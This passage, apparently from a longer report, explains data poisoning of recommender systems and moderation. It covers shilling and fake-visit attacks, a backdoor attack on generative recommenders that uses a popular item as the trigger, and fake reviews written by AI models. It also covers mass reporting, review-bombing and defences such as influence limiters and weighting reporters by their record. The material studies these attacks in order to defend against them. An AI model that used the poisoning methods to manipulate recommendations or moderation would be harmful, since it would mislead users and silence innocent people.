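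An operator might miss the attack because the system's average error, shown in the last column, hardly changed. Overall accuracy can similarly hide a classifier's failure on one class. Lam and Riedl admitted that an operator could easily have caught these particular fake users another way, because each rated practically every film.

Attacks based on little knowledge can also backfire. When an attack used 100 fake users of the simpler type to try to demote films under the item-based method, the films appeared in the top 40 more than three times as often as before. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this.

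Under the method based on similar users, films with few ratings gained most from the attack, and the number of ratings a film already had explained about 87% of the variation in how much the attack helped it. The item-based method showed no such pattern. Lam and Riedl advised operators to protect new items by collecting their first ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. A long-standing MovieLens member had been convinced that people were shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard for signs of it and found none.

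### Attacks designed for one algorithm

Later researchers computed fake profiles to exploit a particular recommender. This is the same nested problem as choosing which labels to flip, because the attacker has to predict what the system will learn from the false data. Li, Wang, Singh and Vorobeychik attacked matrix factorisation this way in 2016. In 2021, Huang and colleagues attacked deep-learning recommenders, which use neural networks to capture more complicated patterns.

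Such attacks usually work better than the older methods on the systems they were designed for, but they require far more knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the assumptions behind 14 types of attack. The 2016 and 2021 attacks both require all the ratings and the design of the model, and the 2016 attack also requires the model's learned parameters. Ten of the 14 assume that the attacker has the complete record of who rated what.

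Few outsiders have that for a live service. But the assumption is only a modest weakness in the research, because Lam and Riedl's attacker needed only public averages, and companies such as Amazon have released large sets of reviews for research. A bigger limitation is that nearly all of these studies test their attacks on stored data, where fake users cost nothing to create and no fraud team is looking for them.

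### False visits on working websites

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, went further and attacked live services. Their targets were lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend on how often users visit two items together. A typical score for how closely items *i* and *j* are related is:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

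Here *w_ij* is the number of times people visited both items, and *w_i* and *w_j* are each item's total visits. Suppose a video has 5,000 visits. It shares 200 of them with a popular video that has 10,000 visits, which gives a score of 0.000004. It shares only five with an obscure video that has 200 visits, but this gives a higher score of 0.000005. A few extra visits can therefore matter a lot for an obscure item. YouTube's published method excluded videos with very few views from these lists.

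The team spent three weeks trying to promote 20 items and demote another 20 on each of five sites: YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On YouTube, each promoted video ended up in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. On Yelp, promoted restaurants appeared on the pages of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn each promoted person gained about 15 appearances. Demotion took more false visits because the attacker had to push several other items into a list to force one out.

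For each video promoted on YouTube, the videos whose recommendation lists changed had over 600,000 views in total. Most of these were past views, so the figure indicates the size of the potential audience. The researchers did not measure how many people saw or clicked on the promoted video. The sites may have changed in the years since.

Real visitors saw altered recommendations during the experiment. The researchers judged the risk to be very low, kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

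They also tested a simple countermeasure on synthetic data, in which the site showed only a range of views, such as 2,000 to 4,000, instead of the exact count. This reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because exact counts help an attacker work out where false visits will have the most effect. A site can also give more weight to visits from registered users, as eBay already appeared to do.

### Attacks with very few accounts

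Older experiments typically needed fake users to make up at least 1% of the total, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to promote an item with 0.05%, or 500 accounts on the same site. Their attacker has part of the site's data, or data from a similar service, but does not know which recommender the site uses.

The attack works through an intermediate item. It is hard to get an unfamiliar book recommended to people who show no interest in its subject, but much easier to promote a book that already suits them. The fake users promote the suitable book and create an association between the two, which helps promote the unfamiliar one too.

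On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, ten fake accounts (0.1%) got the target book into the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience, and five accounts (0.05%) did so for 0.38%. An older attack with the same numbers of accounts achieved 0% in both cases.

These percentages represent very few people. The reported rates for this audience rise in steps of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050. If the audience had 1,050 members, ten fake accounts reached 12 people and five reached four. On the MovieLens data, 0.05% meant a single fake user, and the target's share of top-20 lists rose from 5.8% to 6.2% with one recommender. In the other set of runs, the share without an attack was 5.4%, so variation between runs was about as large as the apparent effect. Mao and colleagues warn against treating the results as direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

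In the same experiments, popular items were sometimes easier to promote than rarely rated ones. With one recommender, when the audience was a random third of users and 0.1% of accounts were fake, a book from the less popular half of the catalogue went from zero to 0.15% of top-20 lists. A book from the most popular 5% went from 0.67% to 0.97%, twice the gain. Fake ratings can easily move an obscure item's average, but to enter a short list the item must outrank nearly everything else in the catalogue.

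Many recommender systems now learn from the text of reviews as well as from star ratings, and some recent attacks exploit this. Yang, Li and colleagues used AI models to write reviews to accompany the false ratings, and assumed that the attacker had only part of the data. The reviews give a plausible reason for each rating and can also persuade human readers. They report that their fake profiles influenced unfamiliar recommenders more than those from earlier attacks did, and were harder to detect. Their previous attack used GPT-2, an early language model whose reviews were often incoherent or factually wrong.

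In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied federated recommenders, which collect only model updates from users' devices. Malicious participants can send false updates directly, without inventing ratings. They also receive the current shared model in every round, so they know much more than an ordinary user of a shop would. The goal was to promote an item to one group, such as health supplements to older people, while leaving other people's recommendations alone. The attack worked when 0.1% of users were malicious. Such a narrow attack is harder to notice because most people who might complain never see the item.

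Generative recommenders treat recommendation as text prediction. They give each item a code made of several symbols and produce the code of the next item one symbol at a time. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a system recommend a chosen item right after a popular one. In a first test, 1% of the training histories were fake. For histories that ended with the popular item, the share of top-ten lists that included the chosen item rose by 43.3 percentage points on a dataset of industrial products, 33.5 points on office products and 9.8 points on short videos. When the fake histories left out the popular item, the gains were 0.1, 0.0 and 1.3 points.

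This is a form of backdoor poisoning, with the popular item as the trigger. The attacker does not have to supply the trigger later, because ordinary customers do so whenever they look at the popular item. But the large gains apply only to those customers. If 1% of histories end with the popular item, a gain of 43.3 points among them adds 0.43 points to the average across all users.

### How much promoted content ordinary users see

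Most of these studies train a recommender once on poisoned data and then examine its recommendations. A live recommender keeps learning from how people respond to what it shows them, so the effect of early manipulation might grow or fade. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates this loop over 30 rounds. In each round, coordinated accounts interact with promoted items, the recommender updates and shows ten items to each of the other users, and those users' simulated responses feed into the next round.

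The main measure was the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots filled by promoted items, minus the share in a matching run without the attack. The main experiments had 200 users and 1,000 items, of which 40 were promoted. The table gives this increase in percentage points when the accounts concentrated on the same items at around the same time.

| Data | Random recommendations | Most popular items | Score combining popularity, taste and other signals |
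|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.01 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | −0.03 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.02 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The attack had no effect on random recommendations, because they don't depend on user behavior. A recommender that rewards popularity was far more vulnerable, and on the music data, promoted items took nearly half of all slots. The same number of coordinated actions had less effect on this data when the simulation included more ordinary users, so the size of the attack relative to the audience matters.

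The results differed for LightGCN, a recommender that learns from links between users and items. On MovieLens data, fake profiles had practically no effect until they made up about 20% of users. At 25%, the promoted film filled about 3.5% of ordinary users' recommendation slots. A film can appear only once in each list, so with ten slots per list, about 35% of lists would have contained it.

This may not contradict the finding that 0.05% of users can be enough, because the two studies measure different things. In the best result for *IndirectAD* on Amazon books, the target appeared in 1.14% of lists with 20 places each, or 0.057% of the slots, which would be close to zero on Li and colleagues' measure. Mao and colleagues also optimised their fake profiles, while Li and colleagues used simple ones that linked the target to popular films.

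In another test, on a smaller film dataset, fake profiles amounting to 5% of users moved a little-known film up by an average of 1,253 places, but not into any user's top 20. Many older studies would have counted that rise as a success, although no user would have seen the difference. The film reached 5.5% of top-20 lists when the fake profiles amounted to 10% of users, and 97% when they amounted to 20%.

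The simulation is better suited to comparing recommenders than to predicting what would happen on a particular platform. Its users respond according to a formula the researchers wrote, and the coordinated accounts do not adapt.

### Finding the fake profiles

Detectors look for profiles that differ from those of honest users, such as accounts with too many ratings or groups of accounts that acted on the same items within minutes of each other. The simplest of these checks would catch Lam and Riedl's fake users. More recent attacks are designed to imitate ordinary behaviour, and detectors do worse against them.

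Mao and colleagues tested a published detector that starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion to connected users and items. It scored at most 0.22 on the detection measure that Dey and Islam also used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so it usually rated the fake users as less suspicious than honest ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.78, but an operator would need to know some of the fake accounts already to have a reason to do so. A simple check for unusual combinations of items scored 0.72 against ten fake accounts and 0.67 against five. Versions of the attack with a weaker link between the two items were sometimes harder to detect, but with ten accounts they also promoted the target less.

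Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest users, because fake users are so rare. Suppose a site has a million honest users and 500 fake ones, and a detector catches 90% of the fake users but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 450 fake users and 10,000 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts are fake. For at least half of them to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.045% of honest users.

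How the operator uses the list matters as much as the error rate. Suspending 10,000 innocent customers would be much worse than most of these attacks. Leaving their ratings out of the next training run would hardly affect them, though other users would lose some useful information. The operator could also give suspicious ratings less weight, as Koren and colleagues proposed, or ask for more proof that an account is genuine.

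Li and colleagues tested defences that adjust the ranking of items instead of targeting accounts. Lowering the score of items that received synchronised activity reduced the reach of promoted content in all six combinations of data and recommender. Making lists more varied often did not help and sometimes gave promoted items more space. The simulation used an error-free measure of synchronisation to apply the penalty. On a real site, fans of a band or people sharing emergency information also act at the same time, so Li and colleagues recommend extra checks in such cases rather than automatic suppression.

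### Giving influence only to raters who have been useful

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter restricts how much harm any account can do, based on how useful that account has been so far. It does not try to identify fake users.

The system keeps a separate record for each person who receives recommendations, or for each group that receives the same ones. Take Alice again:

1. When another user, Bob, rates an item, the system notes how much his rating changed the prediction for Alice.
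2. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system checks whether Bob's change made the prediction more accurate or less.
3. Bob gains credit if he helped and loses credit if he did harm.
4. His next rating can change a prediction only so far that, in the worst case, the added error does not exceed his credit plus a small starting allowance.

To limit the total damage from *n* fake accounts to *c*, the operator gives each account a starting allowance of *c*/*n*. An account can do more harm than this only after doing at least as much good, so its net damage never exceeds *c*/*n*. Together, the *n* accounts can do at most *c* in net damage, whatever they rate, in whatever order, and however many honest raters there are.

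This defence also gives honest newcomers almost no influence at first. Suppose the system predicts the chance that Alice will like an item, measures the squared error and always starts from 0.5. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, each account has an allowance of 0.01. Bob knows that Alice will like the item, but his first rating can raise the prediction only from 0.50 to about 0.51. If Alice then likes it, his allowance almost doubles. If he is right every time, he needs eight successes before the system accepts his ratings in full. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts, the operator would have to set the starting allowance at 0.0001, and Bob would need 15 successes.

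Bob thus has to submit only seven more ratings when there are a hundred times as many fake accounts. Resnick and Sami proved more generally that the amount of honest information the limiter discards from each rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*).

They also proved that no design can avoid this loss in the worst case. At first, an honest rater with good information looks the same as someone who guesses at random, so any system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the honest rater's. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a system that guarantees limited damage must ignore everyone, which makes its recommendations useless.

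The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A false rating can also distort later predictions, a problem Resnick and Sami left open. They considered it serious because recommenders often use well-known algorithms, so an attacker can work out a rating's later effects. The method also depends on feedback from Alice. If she rarely rates anything, there is little evidence about which other users to trust.

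### Withstanding billions of fake votes

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) applied a similar idea to sites such as Digg, where users vote for items they consider good. The system is named after Sybil attacks, in which one person controls many identities. It can tolerate an unlimited number of fake identities over time, as long as the number voting for any one item stays below a limit, which can be very large.

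Every voter starts with zero trust from Alice. An item is well supported if its voters' total trust exceeds a set threshold. DSybil recommends a well-supported item if there is one, and otherwise a random item. If Alice dislikes the item, its voters lose half of their trust. If she likes it and it was not already well supported, its voters with no trust receive a small amount, and then the trust of all its voters doubles.

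The important rule is that nobody gains trust by voting for an item that already has strong support. Otherwise, fake identities could gain trust by voting for every popular item and then use it to promote a bad one. But the rule also denies trust to honest people who vote for the same good items. Attackers can exploit this by supporting good items so heavily that honest voters never gain any trust.

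The system relies on a pattern in honest voting, namely that a few very active people vote for a large share of the good items. Let *D* be the smallest number of honest voters with Alice's taste who together cover a fraction *f* of the good items. At least a fraction *p* of the available items are good, and each item has at most *W* honest votes and *M* fake ones. The expected number of bad recommendations that Alice follows, *L*, then satisfies:

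$$E[L]\le\frac{1+2p}{p\,f}\;D\,\big\lceil\log_2\big(4(W+M)\big)\big\rceil$$

With *D* = 5, *p* = 0.5, *f* = 0.6 and *W* = 1,000, Alice gets at most about 733 bad recommendations over her whole time on the site if the attacker casts a million fake votes per item. Ten billion fake votes per item, 10,000 times as many, raise that limit by less than two-thirds, to 1,200. Someone who reads 20 stories a day would take 60 days to read 1,200 bad ones.

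Using a year of data from Digg, Yu and colleagues tested the system with up to ten billion fake voters on each item and an average of 1,239 honest ones. About 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% for a user who had used the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4% for one who had used it for a month. New users are the least protected because the system has not had time to learn whose votes are useful to them.

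This does not contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because DSybil still needs a maximum number of fake votes per item, and its losses grow with the logarithm of that number. It also assumes that a few people share Alice's taste and vote often. Someone with unusual interests may have no such voters, and then the limit on bad recommendations can be too high to be useful. Yu and colleagues designed the system for items that are simply good or bad, such as intact or corrupted files, so it does not cover star ratings like Amazon's.

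A later proposal, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, is designed for communities whose members must decide whether to interact with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member and protects several groups of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction falls the longer people take part.

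## Coordinated reports, blocks and one-star reviews

The fake users in recommender attacks pretend to like or dislike items. In other campaigns, often run by real people, accounts complain about a target by reporting its posts, blocking it or giving it one star. Suppose that 300 accounts report a musician's video as hate speech, although it contains none. The reports can do harm by three routes:

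- The penalty route: a rule hides the video or suspends the musician because so many people complained.
- The ranking route: the video stays up, but the complaints lower a score, so the platform shows it to fewer people.
- The training route: the platform uses the reports as labels, and a later model treats similar videos as hate speech, including videos by other musicians.

Only the training route is data poisoning in the strict sense. One campaign can use all three routes at once, and there is usually more public evidence of what the attackers did than of what happened inside the platform.

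### The vulnerability record for Twitter's code

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on GitHub on 31 March 2023. The next day, a developer in Argentina complained there that the code "allows for coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". Two days later, MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the standard public list of software flaws, listed the problem as *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). MITRE would not identify the person who submitted the flaw, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*.

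According to the entry, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many other accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it. MITRE classed this as a denial of service. The target keeps the account but loses some of its audience, so this is an example of the ranking route. The entry also includes the claim that attackers did this "in the wild" in March and April 2023.

The US National Vulnerability Database rated the attack as easy to carry out over the internet, with a high impact on availability. Its ratings give a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. One of them, that an attacker needs no privileges, is debatable because the attack requires many Twitter accounts.

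On 2 June 2023 MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added Twitter's reply that letting users unfollow, mute, block and report, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

The company had a point, because if thousands of people independently block an account, a ranking system should probably factor it in. But a deliberate design can still be easy to abuse, and the company didn't address the developer's complaints about coordinated blocking and the lack of any recourse.

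The evidence that anyone abused it is weak. The entry's references are the GitHub complaint, a copy of the code, a blog post about the algorithm and three tweets. CyberScoop quoted a Twitter user who wrote that "botnet/activist armies" were suppressing accounts this way, and Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, replied by offering a million-dollar bounty "if convicted". Neither the entry nor the article includes before-and-after figures for any account. In February 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added an assessment to the entry that listed exploitation as "none", which contradicts the entry's description.

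Outsiders could not easily use the code to calculate the damage either. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that key parameters, features and model weights were missing, although an accompanying file gave some of the weights used in ranking. The published code is therefore evidence that the ranking route existed in 2023, but the size of its effect and its use by attackers remain unproven.

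### Negative signals in X's code in 2026

Twitter, now called X, has since replaced much of this system. When X released source code in January 2026, it said it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from its "For You" feed (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). If the old reputation score was among them, the attack in the vulnerability record no longer works in its original form.

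Negative feedback still matters on X, but mainly through predictions of how likely a user is to give it. The 2023 code already gave this probability a high weight, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The code that X released in May 2026 predicted four negative actions: choosing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. helloai listed these signals in *X just open sourced its algorithm* while X was still withholding the numerical weights. X published its working weights on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

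The main part of a post's score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here *p_k* is the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take action *k* on the post, and *w_k* is the weight of that action. In August a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report −234. Many people divided the weights and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code, explains the mistake. The formula uses the predicted chance that this viewer will report this post, not a count of past reports. That chance is normally tiny, so the weight has to be large for the prediction to have any effect.

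X keeps adjusting the weights. According to Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, when a like had a weight of 0.708. The weights were still −234 for a report, −58.8 for a mute and −31.2 for a block. Mick describes the change to "not interested" as a larger penalty, but relative to a like the penalty fell, from about 86 likes to about 79, because the weight of a like grew faster.

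False reports could still lower a post's score by changing the prediction. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it (these probabilities are invented). With the December weights, the two terms add up to 0.0708 − 0.0234 = 0.0474. Then suppose hundreds of accounts falsely report the author's posts, X trains its next model on those reports, and the new model raises the viewer's predicted chance of reporting to 0.05%. The sum becomes 0.0708 − 0.117 = −0.0462. X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below all other scores, so the post would practically disappear from the feeds of similar viewers.

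In that case the reports would affect the ranking through training. This would take longer than the attack described in 2023, and the damage could spread to other authors whose posts the model treats as similar. The ranking formula doesn't show whether this happens, because that depends on how X selects its training data and how far honest viewers' behaviour outweighs the false reports. JOPR likewise says that the formula rules out a fixed deduction for each report, but that coordinated reports could still affect training, moderation or other systems.

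On X, moderation is separate from ranking. A visibility system decides whether to show each post, cover it with a warning or drop it. According to JOPR, 26 checks apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author. A post that a classifier has wrongly labelled as spam can therefore be hidden from non-followers while followers still see it, which makes the penalty hard for the author to notice. *X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) reported in August that X was trying out a feature that shows users whether it has restricted their posts. This would help authors tell a restriction from an ordinary loss of interest, though they would still need to find out what caused the restriction.

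### One-star campaigns against apps

On 5 July 2017, a user of the message board 4chan started a thread called "Operation: Mobile Assault", asking people to give CNN's mobile app one star. Many of CNN's critics were angry about how it had handled a story on the maker of an anti-CNN video. According to Digiday's *CNN's mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters*, the app received more than 2,000 one-star reviews within nine hours.

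Appfigures' *CNN for iOS Gets Hit with "Fake" Reviews* has the best measurements. Before the campaign, the iOS app received about 35 new reviews a day. At the peak it received as many as 5,000 a day, more than 95% of them negative. The app fell from third to sixth place among news apps in the US.

Wyrich, in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews*, found that after about two days CNN's Android app still averaged 3.8 stars on Google's store, while one-star reviews had overwhelmed the current version's rating on Apple's. Digiday later reported a one-star rating in both stores. The early difference was probably because Google's average still included older ratings, and hostile ratings shift an average less when there are many honest ones.

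This also explains why resetting its app's rating helped CNN only briefly. CNN released an update on 10 July, which reset the rating on Apple's store. The reset erased the honest ratings along with the hostile ones, so the next wave of hostile reviews had almost no other ratings to outweigh. More than 95% of the new version's reviews were one-star.

The fall from third to sixth place is consistent with the ranking route, but it may instead have happened because people who saw a one-star rating decided not to download the app, and the charts reflected the lost downloads. Bursztein listed the campaign under data poisoning, but nothing in these accounts shows that a model learned anything false from it.

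Three years later, a similar campaign had the opposite effect on an app's rank. Young TikTok users and others gave Donald Trump's campaign app more than 103,000 one-star reviews on Apple's store, which lowered its rating to 1.2. But people had to download the app before they could review it, and Fortune's *TikTok teens target the Trump campaign again* (2020) reports that the extra downloads lifted it to second place in the rankings. The app's rating and rank depended on different things, so a sharp drop in one is poor evidence about the other.

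Removing such reviews is difficult when real people write them. Google worked with CNN's developers to identify spam, but told Digiday that accusing an app of "fake news" did not break its rules. An analyst at App Annie, which tracks the app market, thought the stores could act against bots but would find it hard to police coordinated campaigns by people. Appfigures could not tell whether the CNN reviews came from bots or from a coordinated campaign by people.

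Both stores had faced this problem before. In the weeks after the 2016 presidential election, users left waves of one-star reviews on the apps of CNN, Mic, Quartz and USA Today. Digiday's *Conservative trolls are attacking publishers' app store ratings* found that more than half of that month's reviews of CNN's app on Apple's store were one-star complaints of liberal bias. Some of those reviewers surely meant what they wrote, and a later section discusses how an attack differs from a protest.

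### Mass-reporting networks on Facebook

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published the clearest evidence of organised false reporting. It defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems "to get accounts or content incorrectly taken down", usually to silence people.

Several of the cases come from Vietnam. Pearson reported in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists* that in July 2021 Facebook removed a group called "E47", which had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked. That December the company removed a separate network that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. Gleicher (2021) wrote in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the network had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against its targets.

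Its members mainly used authentic accounts and duplicates (extra accounts run by the same people), so a search for invented identities would have missed many of them. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* reports that the Vietnamese government disputed Meta's description and said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements. Only Meta can see who filed the reports, so outsiders cannot directly check its findings.

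Meta announced more takedowns in 2022, including a network of about 200 accounts operated from Russia that had filed invented complaints of hate speech, bullying and inauthenticity (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*). The Record's *Meta said it disrupted a network of fake accounts* describes the targets as people who posted news about the invasion of Ukraine. Meta (2022) also reported removing a mass-reporting network in Indonesia.

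Meta's *Q4 2022 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) linked an operation in Bolivia to the country's government and ruling party, including people who claimed to belong to a group called "Guerreros Digitales" (digital warriors). The operation's members used fake accounts to praise the government and criticise the opposition, and filed mass reports to try to silence opponents. The operation ran across many services, including Twitter, YouTube, TikTok and Telegram.

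All of these networks were trying to use the penalty route. The evidence for the attempts is good, at least if one trusts Meta's investigators, but the evidence that they succeeded is much weaker. Gleicher gave the number of complaints in the Vietnamese case but not the number of activists who lost a post or an account. It is also unclear from the published descriptions whether false reports entered the training data of Meta's classifiers.

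Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has no section on mass reporting, which may reflect the company's choice of topics more than a decline in the abuse. It describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers were storing them until they looked old enough to be useful, and it classified the case as fraud. Nothing links these accounts to false reports, but a platform can't treat an account's age as proof of good faith when someone can stockpile accounts on this scale.

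### When a suspension has another cause

People who lose an account for no apparent reason often suspect mass reporting. Platforms also make such mistakes without an attack, and several cases in 2026 show how common this can be.

In July 2026 the chat service Discord acknowledged that a bug in its safety systems had been wrongly banning users since May. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) put the number of wrongful bans at around 8,200. A banned user who had recently quarrelled with others could easily have blamed them for the ban.

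The disputed bans at Meta are harder to explain. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a *New York Times* investigation of users who had lost accounts without good reason. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Many blamed Meta's growing use of AI to decide which accounts break its rules. Meta replied that its new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

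Without the underlying counts, it is hard to tell from those percentages how many people Meta wrongly bans. If human reviewers would have made 100,000 mistakes, a system that makes 13% fewer still makes 87,000.

In one of the cases, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material because hackers had taken them over. A user who sees only the ban notice may be unable to tell whether the cause was a hijacked account, a software fault, a bad classifier or a mass-reporting campaign.

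In an older and still disputed example, many gay-themed books lost their sales rankings on Amazon in April 2009 and became hard to find. A hacker claimed to have caused this by getting large numbers of people to flag the books as inappropriate. Amazon blamed a cataloguing error, which it said had affected more than 57,000 books, including titles on health and reproductive medicine. That range fits an internal error better than a campaign against gay-themed books, and the hacker's claim remains unproven, so the episode should not count as a confirmed case of weaponised feedback.

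Evidence of a public call for reports would help a wrongly suspended user judge whether mass reporting was the cause. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, 200 of them because of mass reporting. For a user who knows only that the suspension was wrong, the chance that mass reporting caused it is 2%. Now suppose someone had publicly called for reports against the target in 90% of the mass-reporting cases but only 0.5% of the others. Among users who can point to such a call, 180 were victims of mass reporting and 49 were not, so the chance rises to about 79%.

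The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to real disputes. When a group like E47 openly organises reports, that is strong evidence that it tried to cause a suspension. Proving that the reports caused the suspension requires the platform's own records of when the reports arrived, who sent them, and which rule, model or reviewer made the decision.

### Keeping report counts away from penalties

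Bursztein's advice not to link feedback directly to penalties rules out simple thresholds. A less obvious link can survive even when a reviewer judges every complaint on its merits. If reviewers wrongly remove an acceptable post with probability *e*, and each of *n* reports leads to a separate review, the chance that at least one review ends in removal is:

$$P=1-(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, one report has a 1% chance of getting the post removed, 100 reports have a 63% chance, and 300 have a 95% chance. These figures are too high because real reviewers' mistakes about the same post are not fully independent, but the chance still grows with every report. Hundreds of complaints, as in the Vietnamese case, could get a post removed even by careful reviewers if the platform had them review the post again after each one.

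The operator can prevent this by merging all reports about a post into one case. The chance of wrongful removal then stays near 1% however many reports arrive. Reviewers should reopen the case only for a new reason, such as an edit to the post. The number of reports can still determine how soon someone reviews the post, which is useful when it really is dangerous.

Operators can similarly protect the training route by using the outcome of a review as the label instead of the report. When reviewers reject a false report, the reported post becomes a correct example of acceptable content. If reviewers wrongly uphold the report and the post's author later wins an appeal, the operator should correct the label as well as restore the post. Otherwise the next model may repeat the mistake on other people's content.

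Attackers can use fake likes, as well as reports, to get an innocent owner punished, so Bursztein warned operators not to assume that the owner had paid for the likes. Artificial engagement costs very little. In a test reported in *Social Media Manipulation*, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, spent €252 and got 206,234 views and 17,442 inauthentic comments on advertisements.

It is safer to subtract the fake likes, so that the owner neither gains nor loses by them. Platforms need the same caution with anyone who benefits from an attack. During the campaign against CNN, the Fox News app received slightly more positive reviews than usual and took over third place in the news category, but Appfigures reported no sign that Fox had arranged this.

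### Weighting reporters and spotting coordination

Some reporters are more reliable than others, and an operator that records the outcome of each report can take this into account. A simple rule gives a reporter the weight:

$$w=\frac{u+1}{n+20}$$

Here *n* is the number of the person's past reports that reviewers have decided, and *u* is the number they upheld. The operator chooses the added constants, which here give every new account a weight of 1/20, or 0.05. Someone with 90 of 100 reports upheld has a weight of 91/120, or about 0.76, and someone with none of 20 upheld has a weight of 0.025. So 300 new accounts count for about as much as 20 people with the 90-of-100 record.

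Discourse, the forum software whose flagging rules were described at the start, gives more weight to members with a better record. This is particularly useful against real people with real accounts, because it depends on what they have reported and not on who they are. But honest newcomers have little influence, as they do under Resnick and Sami's influence limiter. A person can also report honestly for years and then join a campaign. If reviewers uphold false reports, the people who filed them gain weight for the next attack.

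The Twitter user who complained to Musk in 2023 suggested a cruder rule, which was to count only mutes, blocks and reports from accounts with a blue check mark. This would make each hostile account more expensive, but it would also mean ignoring these signals from every victim of abuse who doesn't have the mark.

Operators can also look for signs that reporters are acting together. Suppose that a platform has a million people who sometimes report posts, and that two posts by the same author each receive 200 reports. If the reporters were random members of that million, the expected number who reported both posts would be:

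$$\frac{200\times 200}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.04$$

If 150 people reported both posts, chance is not a plausible explanation. The overlap could still be innocent, since the same people may follow the author and have good reason to object to both. Operators need further evidence of coordination, such as identical wording, reports that arrive within seconds of each other, or a long history of joint reports that reviewers rejected.

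Outsiders can't easily measure how well platforms detect coordinated reports, because the reports are private. Tests using purchased engagement give a rough indication of how well platforms detect other fake activity. The NATO centre found that X and YouTube removed the largest share of the fake engagement it had bought, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and VKontakte left most of it in place. Reports from authentic accounts, like those in Vietnam, are likely to be harder to recognise than fake likes, which are cheap and often automated.

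### Human review and appeal

Some false reports will get past all of these checks, so the victim needs a way to reverse the penalty. An appeal is most useful if the second decision does not repeat the errors of the first. Suppose 1% of reported innocent users lose their accounts. If appeal reviewers miss only 10% of these wrongful bans, 0.1% of reported innocent users remain banned. If the appeal relies on the same model and evidence, and therefore repeats 90% of the mistakes, 0.9% remain banned.

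This is the main worry about automated appeals. In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. That month the company flagged for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

A human reviewer is not necessarily better, as Meta's own comparison suggests, and may be just as likely to trust a large number of reports. A useful appeal lets the reviewer see the post or account, the history of the people who reported it and any signs of a hijacking. Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she recovered her accounts only after the *New York Times* intervened.

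## Manipulating votes in Community Notes

Community Notes is a crowdsourced fact-checking programme on X. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors vote on whether each note is helpful. X decides which notes to show the public using a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards notes with support from people who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority isn't enough. Twitter launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar ones.

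About once an hour, X refits a model to all the votes, and one of the fitted numbers determines whether a note appears. The votes are therefore training data, and a campaign of false votes is data poisoning in the strict sense. Attackers may want to hide an accurate note or get a poor one published.

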